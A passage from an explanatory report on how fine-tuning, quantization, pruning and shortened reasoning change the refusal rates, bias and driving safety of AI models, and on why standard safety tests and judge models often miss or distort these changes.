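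Specialising a model doesn't make up for missing safety training. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* reports that models without general instruction training refused 10–31% of harmful medical requests, while models with it refused 37–75%. Clinical fine-tuning had less effect on refusal rates.

### How much safety data restores refusals

Mixing harmful requests paired with refusals into the fine-tuning data only partly restored safety in tests by Qi and colleagues. When they added 250 of these examples while fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, the rate of harmful replies fell from 31.8% to 21.8%. With 1,000 examples it was 22.1%, still four times the rate before fine-tuning.

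Which safety examples a company adds during fine-tuning can matter more than how many it adds. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on seven tasks, adding one safety example for every hundred task examples. They chose the safety examples from two public collections, Aegis and BeaverTails, either at random or with a selection method. The table gives the average share of attacks that succeeded.

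| Model | Task data only | Aegis, random | Aegis, selected | BeaverTails, random | BeaverTails, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 20.2% | 7.5% | 4.3% | 59.2% | 13.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.1% | 13.8% | 4.6% | 50.1% | 12.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 78.8% | 37.8% | 30.0% | 88.3% | 62.4% |

Training on random examples from BeaverTails made every model less safe than training with no safety data. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the collection contains poor examples. Their method compares the model's reply to each harmful request with the reference refusal and picks the requests where the reply falls furthest short, because a model learns little from examples of requests it already refuses.

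With 1% well-chosen safety data, accuracy on the tasks generally changed by no more than about 2 points, but the safer versions also tended to refuse more harmless requests. Mistral, which had weak refusals to begin with, remained unsafe with either collection.

### Fine-tuning and quantization together

Many people fine-tune a model that is already quantized because it fits on a cheaper graphics card. A common method, QLoRA, freezes the 4-bit weights and trains a LoRA correction at higher precision. In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied QLoRA to Llama-2-7B-Chat with just ten harmless conversations, and the success rate of attacks rose from 0.3% to 42.3%. It rose to 16.9% with LLM-QAT, a form of quantization-aware training that adjusts all the weights.

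The 8-bit versions were almost as bad, at 41.7% and 15.1%, so the training probably caused most of the damage and the rounding only a little. Other quantization-aware training may carry the same risk, and Apple and Google both use it. But Llama-2 is an old model, and either company may include refusals in its training data.

König and colleagues' control student suggests that the content of the training answers matters a lot. It was also a copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat trained with 4-bit QLoRA, on far more examples, yet it complied with only 2 of 100 harmful requests. Its training answers came from the original Llama, so training on them should have changed its behaviour little. The two studies used different harmful requests, but that is unlikely to explain a 40-point gap.

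Quantizing a model after fine-tuning can repair some of the damage to its safety. In *Q-realign*, Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca with 5% harmful examples mixed in, which gave a harmful-response score of 40.4%. They then chose the 8-bit rounding to keep the activations for harmless requests close to their previous values and push those for harmful requests further away from them. The score fell to 7.9%, and accuracy on a knowledge test fell by less than a point. When the fine-tuning data was all harmless, the score fell from 3.1% to 0.8%.

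### Shorter reasoning

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, compared reasoning models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters with versions that reason more briefly. They measured how often the models replied safely to 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, and how much of a harmful multi-step task the models completed with tools (AgentHarm). They also tested whether the models' replies acknowledged when the text provided did not answer a question (FaithEval), and how accurately the models answered exam questions in 29 languages (MMLU-ProX).

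Alibaba's Qwen3-8B had the widest range of methods for shortening reasoning. L1 uses reinforcement learning to train a model to keep its reasoning to a set length. TokenSkip leaves out some reasoning tokens. "Be concise" is an added instruction. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on pairs of replies in which the better reply is also the shorter.

| Qwen3-8B version | Safe replies | Harmful tasks completed | Unanswerable questions recognised | Multilingual accuracy | Reasoning tokens on harmful requests |
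|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.8% | 55.5% | 75.8% | 65.9% | 682 |
| L1, exact length | 58.8% | 61.7% | 79.0% | 68.2% | 553 |
| L1, maximum length | 58.0% | 61.3% | 76.2% | 67.2% | 505 |
| "Be concise" | 63.0% | 52.0% | 73.4% | 69.0% | 880 |
| TokenSkip | 65.3% | 54.3% | 75.0% | 60.3% | 500 |
| DPO | 65.0% | 55.4% | 75.0% | 65.6% | 648 |

L1 made the model clearly less safe but better in other languages and at recognising unanswerable questions. On a 1.5-billion-weight model, the same method barely changed the share of safe replies, but recognition of unanswerable questions fell from 51.0% to 34.6%. Someone who tested only one property, or only one model, would have reached the wrong conclusion about the other. The usual reasoning tests don't detect these changes. For example, the DPO version solved 94.8% of school mathematics problems, compared with 94.5% for the original.

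The smaller differences in the table should be read with some caution. A drop of 3.8 points is about 15 of the 400 requests. Each model answered each request only once, and the automatic judge agreed with human labels about 90% of the time.

Shorter reasoning doesn't have to reduce safety. In a Qwen3-8B model that DeepSeek had trained to reason, direct preference optimisation (DPO) cut the reasoning on harmful requests from 1,378 tokens to 376, and safe replies rose from 71.5% to 82.2%. Zeng and colleagues don't separate the effect of DPO from that of the preference data, which may have favoured refusals.

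They offer two conjectures about why safety sometimes falls. Training a model to be brief may overwrite its safety training, as other fine-tuning does. Or the model may use its reasoning to consider whether a request is harmful, and be unable to do so when that reasoning is cut short. They tested neither conjecture, and their results fit neither very well. Instructing the model to "be concise" changes no weights and made its reasoning on harmful requests longer, but safe replies still fell by 5.8 points. TokenSkip produced the shortest reasoning of all, but safe replies fell by only 3.5 points.

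Zeng and colleagues also combine quality and length in an efficiency score:

E = (score ÷ original score)² × √(original length ÷ new length)

An E above 1 counts as a net benefit. A pruned version of the 32-billion-weight QwQ gave safe replies to 54.2% of harmful requests, down from 64.2%, but its reasoning was half as long, so its E is 1.02. A company that chose models by E would therefore consider the pruned version slightly better, despite the 10-point drop in safe replies.

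### Whether small models know less or judge worse

A small model might be safer than a large one because it knows less, or less safe because it is worse at recognising harmful requests. Both can be true at once. The chance that a harmful request gets a useful answer is

share of requests answered × share of those answers that work

As an invented example, suppose a small model answers 80% of requests for help with a cyberattack and 5% of its answers work, while a large model answers 10% of requests and 60% of its answers work. The small model then gives working help on 4% of requests and the large model on 6%, so the small model is slightly safer overall, even though it refuses far less often.

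Zeng and colleagues found both effects. The original 1.5-billion-weight models replied safely to about 20% of harmful requests, a 7-billion-weight model to 30.5% and Qwen3-8B to 68.8%. But the researchers left the smaller models out of the test of harmful multi-step tasks, since lack of ability alone often gave those models scores near zero.

A model can also seem safe because it lacks the ability to give a usable harmful answer. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) examines answers that a judge model had labelled not harmful. In a sample of 200 such answers in Chinese and Hindi from models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, only 40.0% were real refusals, and 51.5% were language problems or unusable text. In larger models, refusals made up 70% to 91% of such answers, depending on the language. A small model that seems safe in Hindi may therefore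 become less safe as its Hindi improves.

Above about 8 billion weights, a model's size does not reliably predict how often it refuses harmful requests. In Cao and colleagues' tests before fine-tuning, Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion weights complied with 3.1%, 1.4% and 2.1% of harmful requests. Mistral's Ministral-8B complied with 24.3%. On Anthropic's own test, its small Haiku 4.5 model did slightly better than the company's larger models. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of size, because the models also differ in their safety training, and some of the small ones were distilled from a larger model.

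A high refusal rate doesn't show good judgement either. Across 21 models in *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), how often a model refused harmless requests had almost no correlation with how often it complied with harmful ones. One model, Airavata, refused 40.7% of harmless requests and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones.

Removing dangerous abilities after training is harder in a small model. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that pruning removed much of the ability to write harmful replies from Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion weights, with a modest loss of usefulness. In the 1.5-billion-weight model, pruning couldn't separate that ability from the model's usefulness. A developer who wants a small model without a particular ability may do better to remove that ability from the teacher model before distillation, as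 Lee and colleagues did.

Which effect matters more depends on the harm. Almost any chat model can write an abusive message, so the refusal rate matters more for harassment. For biological weapons, a small model's lack of knowledge can protect people even if the model rarely refuses, but Google's tests of Gemini 3.7 Flash showed that this protection is shrinking.

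## Whether standard safety tests detect the changes

Most of the experiments so far reduce a model's behaviour to a score. The score may stay the same after compression because the model behaves as before, or because the test does not cover the behaviour that changed. A change in the score may reflect a real difference in the model or only noise from the prompts, the judge or the randomness in the model's replies. Tests for social bias have both problems.

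### Stereotypes in open-ended answers

Most standard safety tests need only a short answer, such as a refusal or a letter from A to C. *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) checked whether these tests miss bias in longer answers. It mainly tested Qwen3.6-27B, an Alibaba model with 27 billion weights, in versions with as little as about 1 bit per weight. The short tests included harmful requests and BBQ, a multiple-choice test of bias. A BBQ question might mention an older and a younger job applicant and ask which one is bad with computers. The correct answer is that nobody can tell, because the question gives no evidence.

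In the first version of the paper, the compressed models refused about 98% of harmful requests and chose the correct BBQ answer about 97% of the time. Ferrara also asked them for open-ended advice in eight languages, with prompts like the landlord's question described earlier. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 5, flagged stereotypes in 23.8% of the answers at 4 bits, 26.7% at 2 bits and 26.6% at 1 bit.

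That range is narrow for such a large difference in compression. Another judge, Qwen3-8B, found far fewer stereotypes in the same answers, but the rate rose steadily with compression, from 4.2% to 5.3% and then 7.8%. Whether bias increased with compression therefore depended on the judge. The rise is the less trustworthy result because, in a separate check, Qwen3-8B's labels had no correlation with those of two judges from other companies, which agreed with each other on 85% of answers.

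Claude's scores also started at 4 bits, so they couldn't show whether the 16-bit original did better. In a December 2026 revision, Ferrara added the original and collected five answers to each of 320 prompts. The table gives the share of answers that endorsed a stereotype, according to two judges.

| Version of Qwen3.6-27B | Measured bits per weight | Claude's labels | Gemini's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
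| Original | 16 | 29.5% | 27.1% |
| 8-bit | 8.5 | 29.9% | 25.9% |
| 4-bit | 5.2 | 30.5% | 26.3% |
| 3-bit | 4.3 | 32.1% | 27.3% |
| 2-bit | 2.8 | 31.9% | 28.8% |
| 1-bit (Bonsai-27B, a separate low-bit model) | 1.1 | 31.3% | 25.4% |

The original model endorsed stereotypes about as often as the compressed versions. Results for Google's Gemma-4-31B were similar, and no version of either model showed a clear rise of 3 points or more. So the short tests missed a problem, but most of it was already in the original. This weakens Ferrara's case for retesting every build, at least for copies with 4 bits or more, and strengthens the case for giving the original an open-ended test. *Quantization Amplifies Determinism, Not Bias* (2026) compares three Qwen3 models at 16, 8 and 4 bits and reaches the conclusion stated in its title.

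A simple count leaves out how severe each stereotype is. Claude labeled 6.4% of the original Qwen's answers as containing a severe stereotype, meaning at least that the model stated it without hedging or applied it to a person because of their group. The share was 10.8% for the 1-bit model. For Gemma, it rose from 5.7% to 10.8% in the 2-bit copy.

Larger changes appeared in the CEB test, where the model has to continue an article that opens with a stereotype. Copies with 4 bits or more continued the articles much as the originals did. In Gemma's 2-bit copy, the share of articles that endorsed the stereotype rose from 28.2% to 45.1% when Claude labeled them, but only from 43.5% to 48.6% when Gemini did. The same copy's score on BBQ rose from 98.7% to 100%, so someone who relied on BBQ would have concluded that compression had made the model slightly fairer.

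Ferrara also counted rebuttals, which are answers that challenge the stereotype or decline to repeat it. In the four versions with 2.8 bits or fewer, the share of rebuttals fell by 25 to 54 percentage points. Refusal tests and BBQ include no prompts that call for a rebuttal, so they can't detect this loss.

However, the 2-bit Qwen had mostly become worse at the task rather than more biased. About a quarter of its answers just repeated the opening and stopped, and among those that continued the article, rebuttals fell by only 3 points. For the 1-bit model, rebuttals fell by 25 points even among answers that continued the article.

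The judges also applied the rebuttal label too often. Of 36 answers that Claude labelled as rebuttals, a human annotator agreed on 19. When Ferrara counted only the answers that both judges labelled as rebuttals, the four losses ranged from 12.5 to 44.4 points, so the size of the loss is uncertain but its direction is fairly clear.

### Answers that flip

An average can stay the same while many individual answers change. In this invented example, a model and its 4-bit copy respond to the same 1,000 harmful requests.

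| | Copy refuses | Copy answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original refuses | 850 | 50 | 900 |
| Original answers | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Both models refuse 90% of the requests, but they disagree on 100 of them. The copy answers 50 requests that the original refused and refuses 50 that the original answered. If a copy loses b refusals and gains c on n requests, then

share of answers that flip = (b + c) ÷ n

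change in refusal rate = (c − b) ÷ n

With 80 losses and 20 gains, the share of flips would still be 10%, but the refusal rate would fall by 6 points.

Labels often flip even when the overall rate of harmful replies barely changes. Kaya found that labels changed on 9.6% of prompts for the 8-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B, as mentioned earlier, 10.1% for Llama-3.2-3B and 3.0% for Qwen3-4B. The rate of harmful replies changed by at most 1.2 points in any of the three models, which was not significant. Running the same 16-bit weights twice gave identical text in all 100 replies checked for each of two models, so the software wasn't adding randomness. Kaya attributes the flips to replies that were already close to the boundary between refusing and complying.

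Requests that a copy answers and its parent refuses are weak evidence that the copy is less safe. The tester also has to count the requests that the copy refuses and its parent answers.

Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, counted flips on a much larger scale. They asked three models 12,148 BBQ questions at five levels of precision, repeating each question five times. The table covers only the questions on which the original never gave the stereotyped answer, and shows the share on which each copy gave it at least once.

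| Model | 8-bit | 6-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 1.3% | 3.4% | 21.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 6.0% |

These percentages can't show a net effect, because the copies could not improve on questions where the originals gave no stereotyped answers. On questions where the originals nearly always gave the stereotyped answer, the 3-bit copies gave it less often (70.6% of the time instead of 95.8%). Overall, though, bias rose at 3 bits. Averaged over the three models, the share of stereotyped answers rose from 17.5% to 24.2%, and the share of answers saying that nobody could tell fell from 76.4% to 63.1%.

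Rath and Maliakkal argue that ordinary quality checks would miss this. They measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. It hardly changed at 8 bits, but their table shows that it rose by between 10% and 83% at 3 bits, so a company would probably have noticed a problem with at least one of the 3-bit copies. They don't report how many answers their software failed to read at each precision. If the 3-bit copies gave more unreadable answers, leaving those out could have moved the averages in either direction.

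Their pruning study gives a better example of a quality check failing. Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, used the same questions on models that might run on small devices. Removing half of Mistral-7B's weights with Wanda raised perplexity by only 3.5%, but stereotyped answers went from 28.2% to 51.9%. BBQ is itself a standard test, and it caught the change. The company just has to run it on the pruned copy. (On the Apple computers in the study, the pruned models were also no smaller or faster than the originals, so there was little reason to use them.)

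The same pruning barely changed Phi-3.5-mini's average rate of stereotyped answers, which fell from 14.9% to 14.4%. But the pruned model gave at least one stereotyped answer on about 800 questions where it had previously given none, or 7.85% of such questions. Improvements on other questions offset these in the average.

Failing to detect losses in safety matters most if they fall on one group of people. Rath and Maliakkal describe a study of 50 quantized models by Hua and colleagues (2026), in which up to 21% of responses flipped between biased and unbiased. The overall bias scores changed by less than 2%, but the results for different demographic groups diverged by as much as 18.6%. Low-confidence answers were 3 to 11 times as likely to flip.

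A tester can look for such patterns by counting gains and losses separately for each group. But with more groups, more differences will appear by chance. Ferrara compared 96 combinations of language and build and expected about five to look significant even if nothing had changed.

### Tests in one language

A model can become less safe in other languages without any change in its English test results. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026) gave three models harmful requests in English, Korean and Arabic. They tested static quantization methods, which fix the rounding scales in advance, and dynamic ones such as LLM.int8(), which set some of the scales while the model runs. The table shows the share of safe replies for two of the models.

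| Model and method | English | Korean | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 83.3% | 15.2% | 31.9% |
| LLM.int8(), dynamic | 83.1% | 13.3% | 28.3% |
| AWQ, static, 4-bit | 80.6% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| GPTQ, static, 4-bit | 78.7% | 6.9% | 15.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 87.1% | 81.3% | 81.4% |
| LLM.int8(), dynamic | 88.1% | 81.8% | 81.8% |
| AWQ, static, 4-bit | 87.7% | 80.2% | 77.6% |
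| GPTQ, static, 4-bit | 87.0% | 74.5% | 72.3% |

The GPTQ-compressed version of Qwen lost 0.1 points in English and 9.1 in Arabic. The original Llama was already unsafe in Korean, so safety differs by language before compression, as does the effect of compression.

Al Hakim and colleagues conclude that dynamic quantization methods are more stable than static ones. But both dynamic methods they tested use 8 bits, while the static methods AWQ and GPTQ use 4, so the number of bits could explain most of the difference. SmoothQuant, a static method that also uses 8 bits, was almost as stable as the dynamic ones on Llama and Qwen.

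Some of the measured loss of safety may reflect a loss of general ability, because the judge put nonsense in a separate category that didn't count as safe. Llama's GPTQ copy also fell from 76.5% to 34.7% on a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge in English, which suggests general damage to the model. A Korean speaker might get fewer refusals and more unusable text from it. The study's bias tests, in five languages, mostly showed small changes in both directions.

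### Replies that are neither safe nor unsafe

In an extreme case from the same study, Gemma-7B compressed with SmoothQuant gave only irrelevant or invalid replies, but two automatic classifiers counted every reply as a successful attack. On one test, the apparent attack success rate rose from 5.4% to 100%. Al Hakim and colleagues recognised the fault and excluded the compressed model from further analysis, but someone reading only the scores would have thought that compression had made the model extremely dangerous.

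Less obvious versions of this problem are widespread in small models. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Shaik, Li and Luo (2026) ran five test suites on 26 models with 124 million to 4 billion weights, a total of 741,312 evaluations. On every suite except BBQ, they scored each reply 0 if it was harmful, 0.5 if ambiguous and 1 if safe. On HarmBench, for example, a reply is ambiguous if it neither complies with the request nor clearly refuses.

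Ambiguous replies were common on the harder tests. On HarmBench, GPT-4o labeled 55% of replies from a group of 16 models as ambiguous, and Llama 3.1 405B labeled 47% that way. On Simple Safety Tests, a set of short, obviously unsafe requests, the figures were 6% and 3%.

An average score then depends heavily on what an ambiguous reply is worth, as in this invented example.

| | Harmful | Ambiguous | Safe | Score if ambiguous = 0.5 | If ambiguous = 0 | If ambiguous = 1 |
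|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Model B | 35% | 10% | 55% | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

Model B ranks first if ambiguous replies get half credit or none, and Model A ranks first if they count as safe. Shaik and colleagues tried several such scoring rules on the real data. With GPT-4o's labels, the gap between a model's best and worst rank averaged 7.4 places out of 16 on HarmBench and less than one place on Simple Safety Tests.

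An incoherent reply is hard to classify because it does no harm but also gives no evidence that the model would refuse if it could write properly. A reply that hits the length limit is hard to classify because the next sentence might have contained either a refusal or the instructions the user asked for. In Kaya's tests, the judge and the human labels disagreed on 27.9% of replies that hit the limit and on 12.9% of those that ended before it.

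Shaik and colleagues found more ambiguous labels where replies were less fluent and less coherent. They could predict whether a label would be ambiguous from features of the prompts, replies and models, with about 80% accuracy on two of the tests, even for models they hadn't used to build the predictor. This is good evidence that the label partly measures how well a model writes. But nobody checked the ambiguous replies by hand, so some may really be halfway between safe and harmful.

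Multiple-choice tests have this problem too. One small DeepSeek model often replied "Okay" instead of choosing A, B or C, and its accuracy on BBQ was close to zero. Rath and Maliakkal saw something similar when they pruned weights at random. The share of stereotyped answers settled at about 33%, the rate expected from guessing among three options. At 70% pruning, 99.9% of Phi-3.5-mini's answers were unreadable.

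The same effect can distort a comparison between a parent and its copy. Suppose the parent refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests and answers 10, for a score of 0.90. Compression turns 30% of both kinds of reply into gibberish, which leaves 63 refusals, 7 harmful answers and 30 ambiguous replies. The score falls to 0.78, even though the copy gives fewer harmful answers.

Shaik and colleagues suggest multiplying the score by the share of replies that are not ambiguous. In this example that gives 0.55, which makes the copy look even worse. They offer the adjusted score as a warning sign, not a measure of safety. They also recommend reporting the ambiguous share separately, which is more useful here because it would show that the copy is broken but not more harmful.

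### What a valid comparison must control

As in the pharmacy example, both models need to answer prompts that match the product's use, which for an advice app include open-ended questions. It also helps to run an 8-bit copy on the same prompts, as Kaya did, to see how many labels flip when the weights hardly change.

Testers also have to use the same language for the original model and the copy. In Ferrara's main test, the prompts in each language concern a different nationality. It is therefore fair to compare the original and a copy on the French prompts, but a difference between French and Chinese results could come from the subject of the questions. To compare languages, a tester needs translations of the same prompts.

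Length limits affect compressed models more when compression makes their answers long and repetitive. Gemma's 2-bit copy often repeated itself, and 56.6% of its advice answers hit Ferrara's limit of 4,096 tokens. In one comparison with reasoning turned on, this copy endorsed stereotypes slightly less often than the 4-bit copy (19.3% against 20.9%). When Ferrara doubled the limit, the 2-bit copy endorsed them more often (20.4% against 16.1%).

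A judge's scores for the same answers can change from one day to the next. Ferrara had Gemini score 150 answers, then score them again a day later. The first time, Gemini labelled 75 as endorsing a stereotype. The second time, it dropped 24 of those labels and added none. The program that sent Gemini the answers had begun adding about 520 tokens to each request, and Ferrara suspects that an automatic update to the program was responsible. If someone had scored a parent before the update and its copy afterwards, the copy would have looked less biased even if it was just as biased. A tester can prevent this by using the same version of the judge throughout and scoring both models in the same batch. Some human labels are still necessary, because a judge can make the same mistakes every time.

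Labels such as "4-bit" are too vague to identify a build, and they can also exaggerate the compression. Ferrara's "4-bit" Qwen file, for example, averages 5.2 bits per weight. The factor of 3 to 14 in Ferrara's August essay was described earlier as the amount by which labels understate compression, but it matches how many times smaller the compressed weights are than the originals.

The description of the build should also include settings such as reasoning. Turning reasoning on cut the 8-bit Qwen's rate of stereotyped answers from 29.9% to 17.1%, but barely changed Gemma's, from 31.1% to 30.2%. If a company tests Qwen with reasoning on and then turns it off to make the product faster, it will underestimate how often users see stereotypes, even though the weights are the same.

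## Whether a compressed model that matches its original also acts safely in real time

In a closed-loop test such as driving, a compressed copy that steers slightly differently from its original soon receives inputs the original never received. The car also keeps moving while the model computes, so delay matters as well as accuracy.

### Speed against accuracy in braking

A car travelling at speed v covers vt metres while its computer takes t seconds to react. It then needs another v²/(2a) metres to stop if it brakes at a constant rate a:

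stopping distance = vt + v²/(2a)

A car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and braking at 8 m/s² takes 25 metres to stop. A detector that needs 300 milliseconds to recognise a pedestrian adds 6 metres, and one that needs 100 milliseconds adds 2. If someone steps out 29 metres ahead, the car with the faster detector stops 2 metres short of them, while the car with the slower one hits them at about 20 km/h.

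The fast detector prevents a collision only when the pedestrian appears between 27 and 31 metres ahead, and this gain has to outweigh any pedestrians it fails to see. Let F(d) be the share of pedestrians who step out less than d metres ahead, where d is the stopping distance, and let m be the share that the detector never recognises. Then

share hit = F(d) + (1 − F(d)) × m

The table uses invented figures for two roads. The slow detector misses 1% of pedestrians and the fast one misses 3%.

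| Road | Step out within 27 m | Step out within 31 m | Hit, slow detector | Hit, fast detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy city road | 5% | 9% | 9.9% | 7.9% |
| Open country road | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 3.1% |

The fast detector is safer in the city but more dangerous in the country, where few people step out at close range. Its advantage in the city disappears once it misses more than about 5% of pedestrians.

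Counting collisions also makes the fast detector look safer than it is. The slow detector's extra collisions happen at 8 m/s or less, because the car has already begun to brake. When a detector misses the pedestrian entirely, the car hits them at 20 m/s, with more than six times the energy. A tester who weighted collisions by severity would accept fewer misses in exchange for a faster detector.

Missing a pedestrian in one frame is less serious when the detector is fast. In 300 milliseconds the fast detector processes three frames, so if it misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames and the errors are independent, it misses them in all three only 0.1% of the time. But the errors may not be independent, since a detector that misses a person in dark clothing in one frame will probably miss them in the next. Testers therefore need to know whether compression adds scattered errors, which each delay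 detection by a fraction of a second, or makes the detector consistently miss certain people.

### Scoring accuracy and delay together

Li, Wang and Ramanan (2020), in *Towards Streaming Perception*, combined accuracy and delay in one score. An ordinary test compares a detector's output with the video frame it was given, however long it took. Their test compares the true state of the world at each moment with the most recent output the detector has finished:

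streaming error = L({yᵢ, ŷ_φ(tᵢ)})

Here yᵢ is the true position of every object at time tᵢ, φ(tᵢ) selects the latest output ŷ that was ready before tᵢ, and L is any ordinary measure of error. A slow detector scores worse because its boxes show where the cars and pedestrians used to be.

Li and colleagues ran existing detectors on 24 videos of city driving, filmed at 30 frames a second. They scored the detectors by average precision, which goes up to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more objects and places them more accurately.

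| Detector | Time per frame | Streaming score | Large objects | Medium-sized objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 700 ms | 6.2 | 9.3 | 3.6 |
| Intermediate | 57 ms | 12.0 | 24.3 | 7.9 |
| Fast | 31 ms | 6.0 | 18.1 | 0.5 |

The most accurate detector scored 38.0 when delay didn't count. The fast one kept up with every frame, but only by shrinking the images to a fifth of their width and height. When delay counted, the two scored about the same. But the fast detector was better at finding large objects, which are often close to the car, and it found almost no medium-sized ones.

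The best detector also depended on the rest of the system. When Li and colleagues added software to forecast where each object would move, the score rose to 16.7. With forecasting, a slower, more accurate detector (93 milliseconds) did best, scoring 17.8. A company that compresses its detector to save 40 milliseconds could therefore make its system less safe if its forecasting already makes up for the delay.

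Researchers have since extended this kind of scoring. *Towards Latency-Aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2025) applies it to cameras that locate objects in three dimensions. *SlackDrive* (2026) defines a driving score based on both the quality of a plan and whether the computer can produce it in time. Existing simulators usually pause while the model computes, so being slow doesn't hurt a model's results. For robot arms, *Reflex* (2026) measures the model's delay on real hardware and adds it to the simulation, so objects keep moving during the delay.

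In *DrivingBench* (2026), general-purpose models drove a real Toyota Corolla that kept rolling while they generated their responses. The median time before a motion command ranged from 4.9 seconds for OpenAI's Astra to 22.2 seconds for Anthropic's Fable. The car typically moved about 4 metres between the last image Astra received and the moment the car accepted its command. Fable's stop-and-go driving made steering harder because the wheel turned only once the car was rolling. The wheel took a median of 4.0 seconds to make 90% of a steering change after a standing start, compared with 1.9 seconds when the car was already moving.

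At 20 m/s, a car travels 98 metres in 4.9 seconds. A general-purpose model that takes that long to respond would fail at driving at that speed, so it can't serve as a useful standard for a driving variant. A much less capable model that responds in a tenth of a second could easily be safer.

Running two models at different speeds can keep some of the larger model's reasoning. *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (2026) pairs a slow language model with a fast controller and tests them in a closed-loop driving simulation, using delays measured on consumer hardware. At the rates in the title, a car at 20 m/s would get new reasoning every 4 metres and a new control command every metre.

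### How small errors grow

Suppose that compression pushes a car 1 centimetre further off course with every decision. Let e_k be the distance from the intended path after k decisions, δ the new error from each decision, and λ the fraction of the old error that is left after the model reacts to it:

e_(k+1) = λe_k + δ

If a model driving a car adds 1 centimetre of error with each decision but also corrects a tenth of its existing error, the car settles 10 centimetres from its path. If the existing error instead grows by a tenth each time, the car is about 1.6 metres away after 30 decisions. A test on recorded driving mostly measures the error added by each decision, because the recording returns the model to the original path at every step. The test can therefore miss that a compressed copy has become worse at correcting its course.

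Chen, Chamadol and colleagues (2026), in *Quantizing in the Loop*, found this problem in robot models with 2-bit weights. In one simulated task, the full-precision model opened the middle drawer of a cabinet. The 2-bit copy started from the same position, reached for the upper drawer and stalled. The researchers trace such failures partly to calibration data, which usually comes from demonstrations by people. For an output

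y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

rounding can leave a large error in w₂ if x₂ is nearly always zero in the demonstrations. An error of 0.3 in w₂ changes y by only 0.003 when x₂ is 0.01. Once the robot drifts into a position where x₂ is 1, the same rounding error changes y by 0.3 and pushes the robot further away.

Chen, Chamadol and colleagues let the 2-bit copy act 256 times in simulation, then used the situations it got into as extra calibration data. On a test with altered camera angles and starting positions, this gave the GR00T N1.7 model a success rate of 57.5%, compared with 55.9% for the best existing 2-bit method. Further training of a few scaling values raised the rate to 60.4%, close to the original's 61.8%. On a real robot arm, a 2-bit copy made this way succeeded in 58 of 75 trials, and the original in 59.

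### A driving policy compressed in stages

*A Closed-Loop Evaluation of Capability Loss and Recovery in Compressed Driving Policies* (Irfan, Khatim and Arief, 2026) is the most detailed test of how each compression step affects driving. Irfan and colleagues trained a model to drive a small simulated vehicle at up to 0.4 m/s. Separate software turned the camera images into 29 numbers, such as the vehicle's position in its lane and the distance to a stop line. They compressed only the actor, a small network that turned those numbers into a speed and a turning rate.

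The vehicle had five tasks:

- C0: follow a lane around a small loop
- C1: do the same on a larger loop
- C2: avoid pedestrians crossing the larger loop
- C3: stop at a stop sign, wait and drive on
- C4: handle both pedestrians and the stop sign.

Ten versions of the actor drove each task eight times, for 400 runs. To pass a task, a version had to meet fixed limits on collisions, lane failures, stop violations and other measures. It also had to pass the preservation test, meaning it couldn't do worse than the original by more than a set margin. The researchers set every limit before they saw any results.

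Pruning cut each of the actor's two hidden layers from 256 units to 64, which reduced the actor from 73,986 parameters to 6,210. The table shows the results.

| Version of the actor | Tasks failed |
|---|---|
| Pruned | All five |
| Pruned, then distilled on C4 only | C0, C1, C2 |
| Pruned, then distilled on all five tasks | None |
| The same, then rounded to 8-bit integers | C3, C4 |
| Pruned and distilled on all five tasks, then trained for 8-bit integers | C3, C4 |
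| Pruned and distilled on all five tasks, then converted to 16-bit floating point | None |
| Pruned, then rounded to 8-bit integers without distillation | All five |
| Original size, rounded to 8-bit integers | None |

The two distilled versions had the same teacher and the same amount of training, and differed only in the driving situations in which the student imitated the teacher. The version trained on the combined task completed every run with a stop sign but couldn't reliably follow an ordinary lane. This is similar to the chat models that lost refusals when their distillation data contained none, but here the missing examples were of ordinary driving.

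The two 8-bit versions that failed C3 and C4 had opposite faults. The version that Irfan and colleagues rounded after training stopped correctly at the sign but didn't finish five of eight C3 runs, and it could sit at the line until time ran out. The version with quantization-aware training drove through the stop in four of eight C3 runs and seven of eight C4 runs. Irfan and colleagues suggest that to stop and restart, a model must change its behaviour sharply in response to small changes near the line, whereas it can keep correcting small errors in lane position. They don't claim to know what changed inside the network.

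Reducing precision to 8 bits can't by itself explain the failures, because the full-sized actor could still do all five tasks at 8 bits. Another small 8-bit version, trained only on C4 during both distillation and quantization-aware training, failed the three tasks without a stop sign but had no recorded failures on the two with one. The small network could apparently handle the stop sign at 8 bits, but none of the small 8-bit versions handled all five tasks.

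How closely a version copied the original's actions poorly predicted how well it drove. The version that ran through stops matched the original more closely than the one that froze, and the full-sized 8-bit actor would have failed the similarity test even though it passed every driving task. A company that approved builds based on similarity would therefore have rejected a safe build and preferred the one that ran through stops to the less dangerous one that froze.

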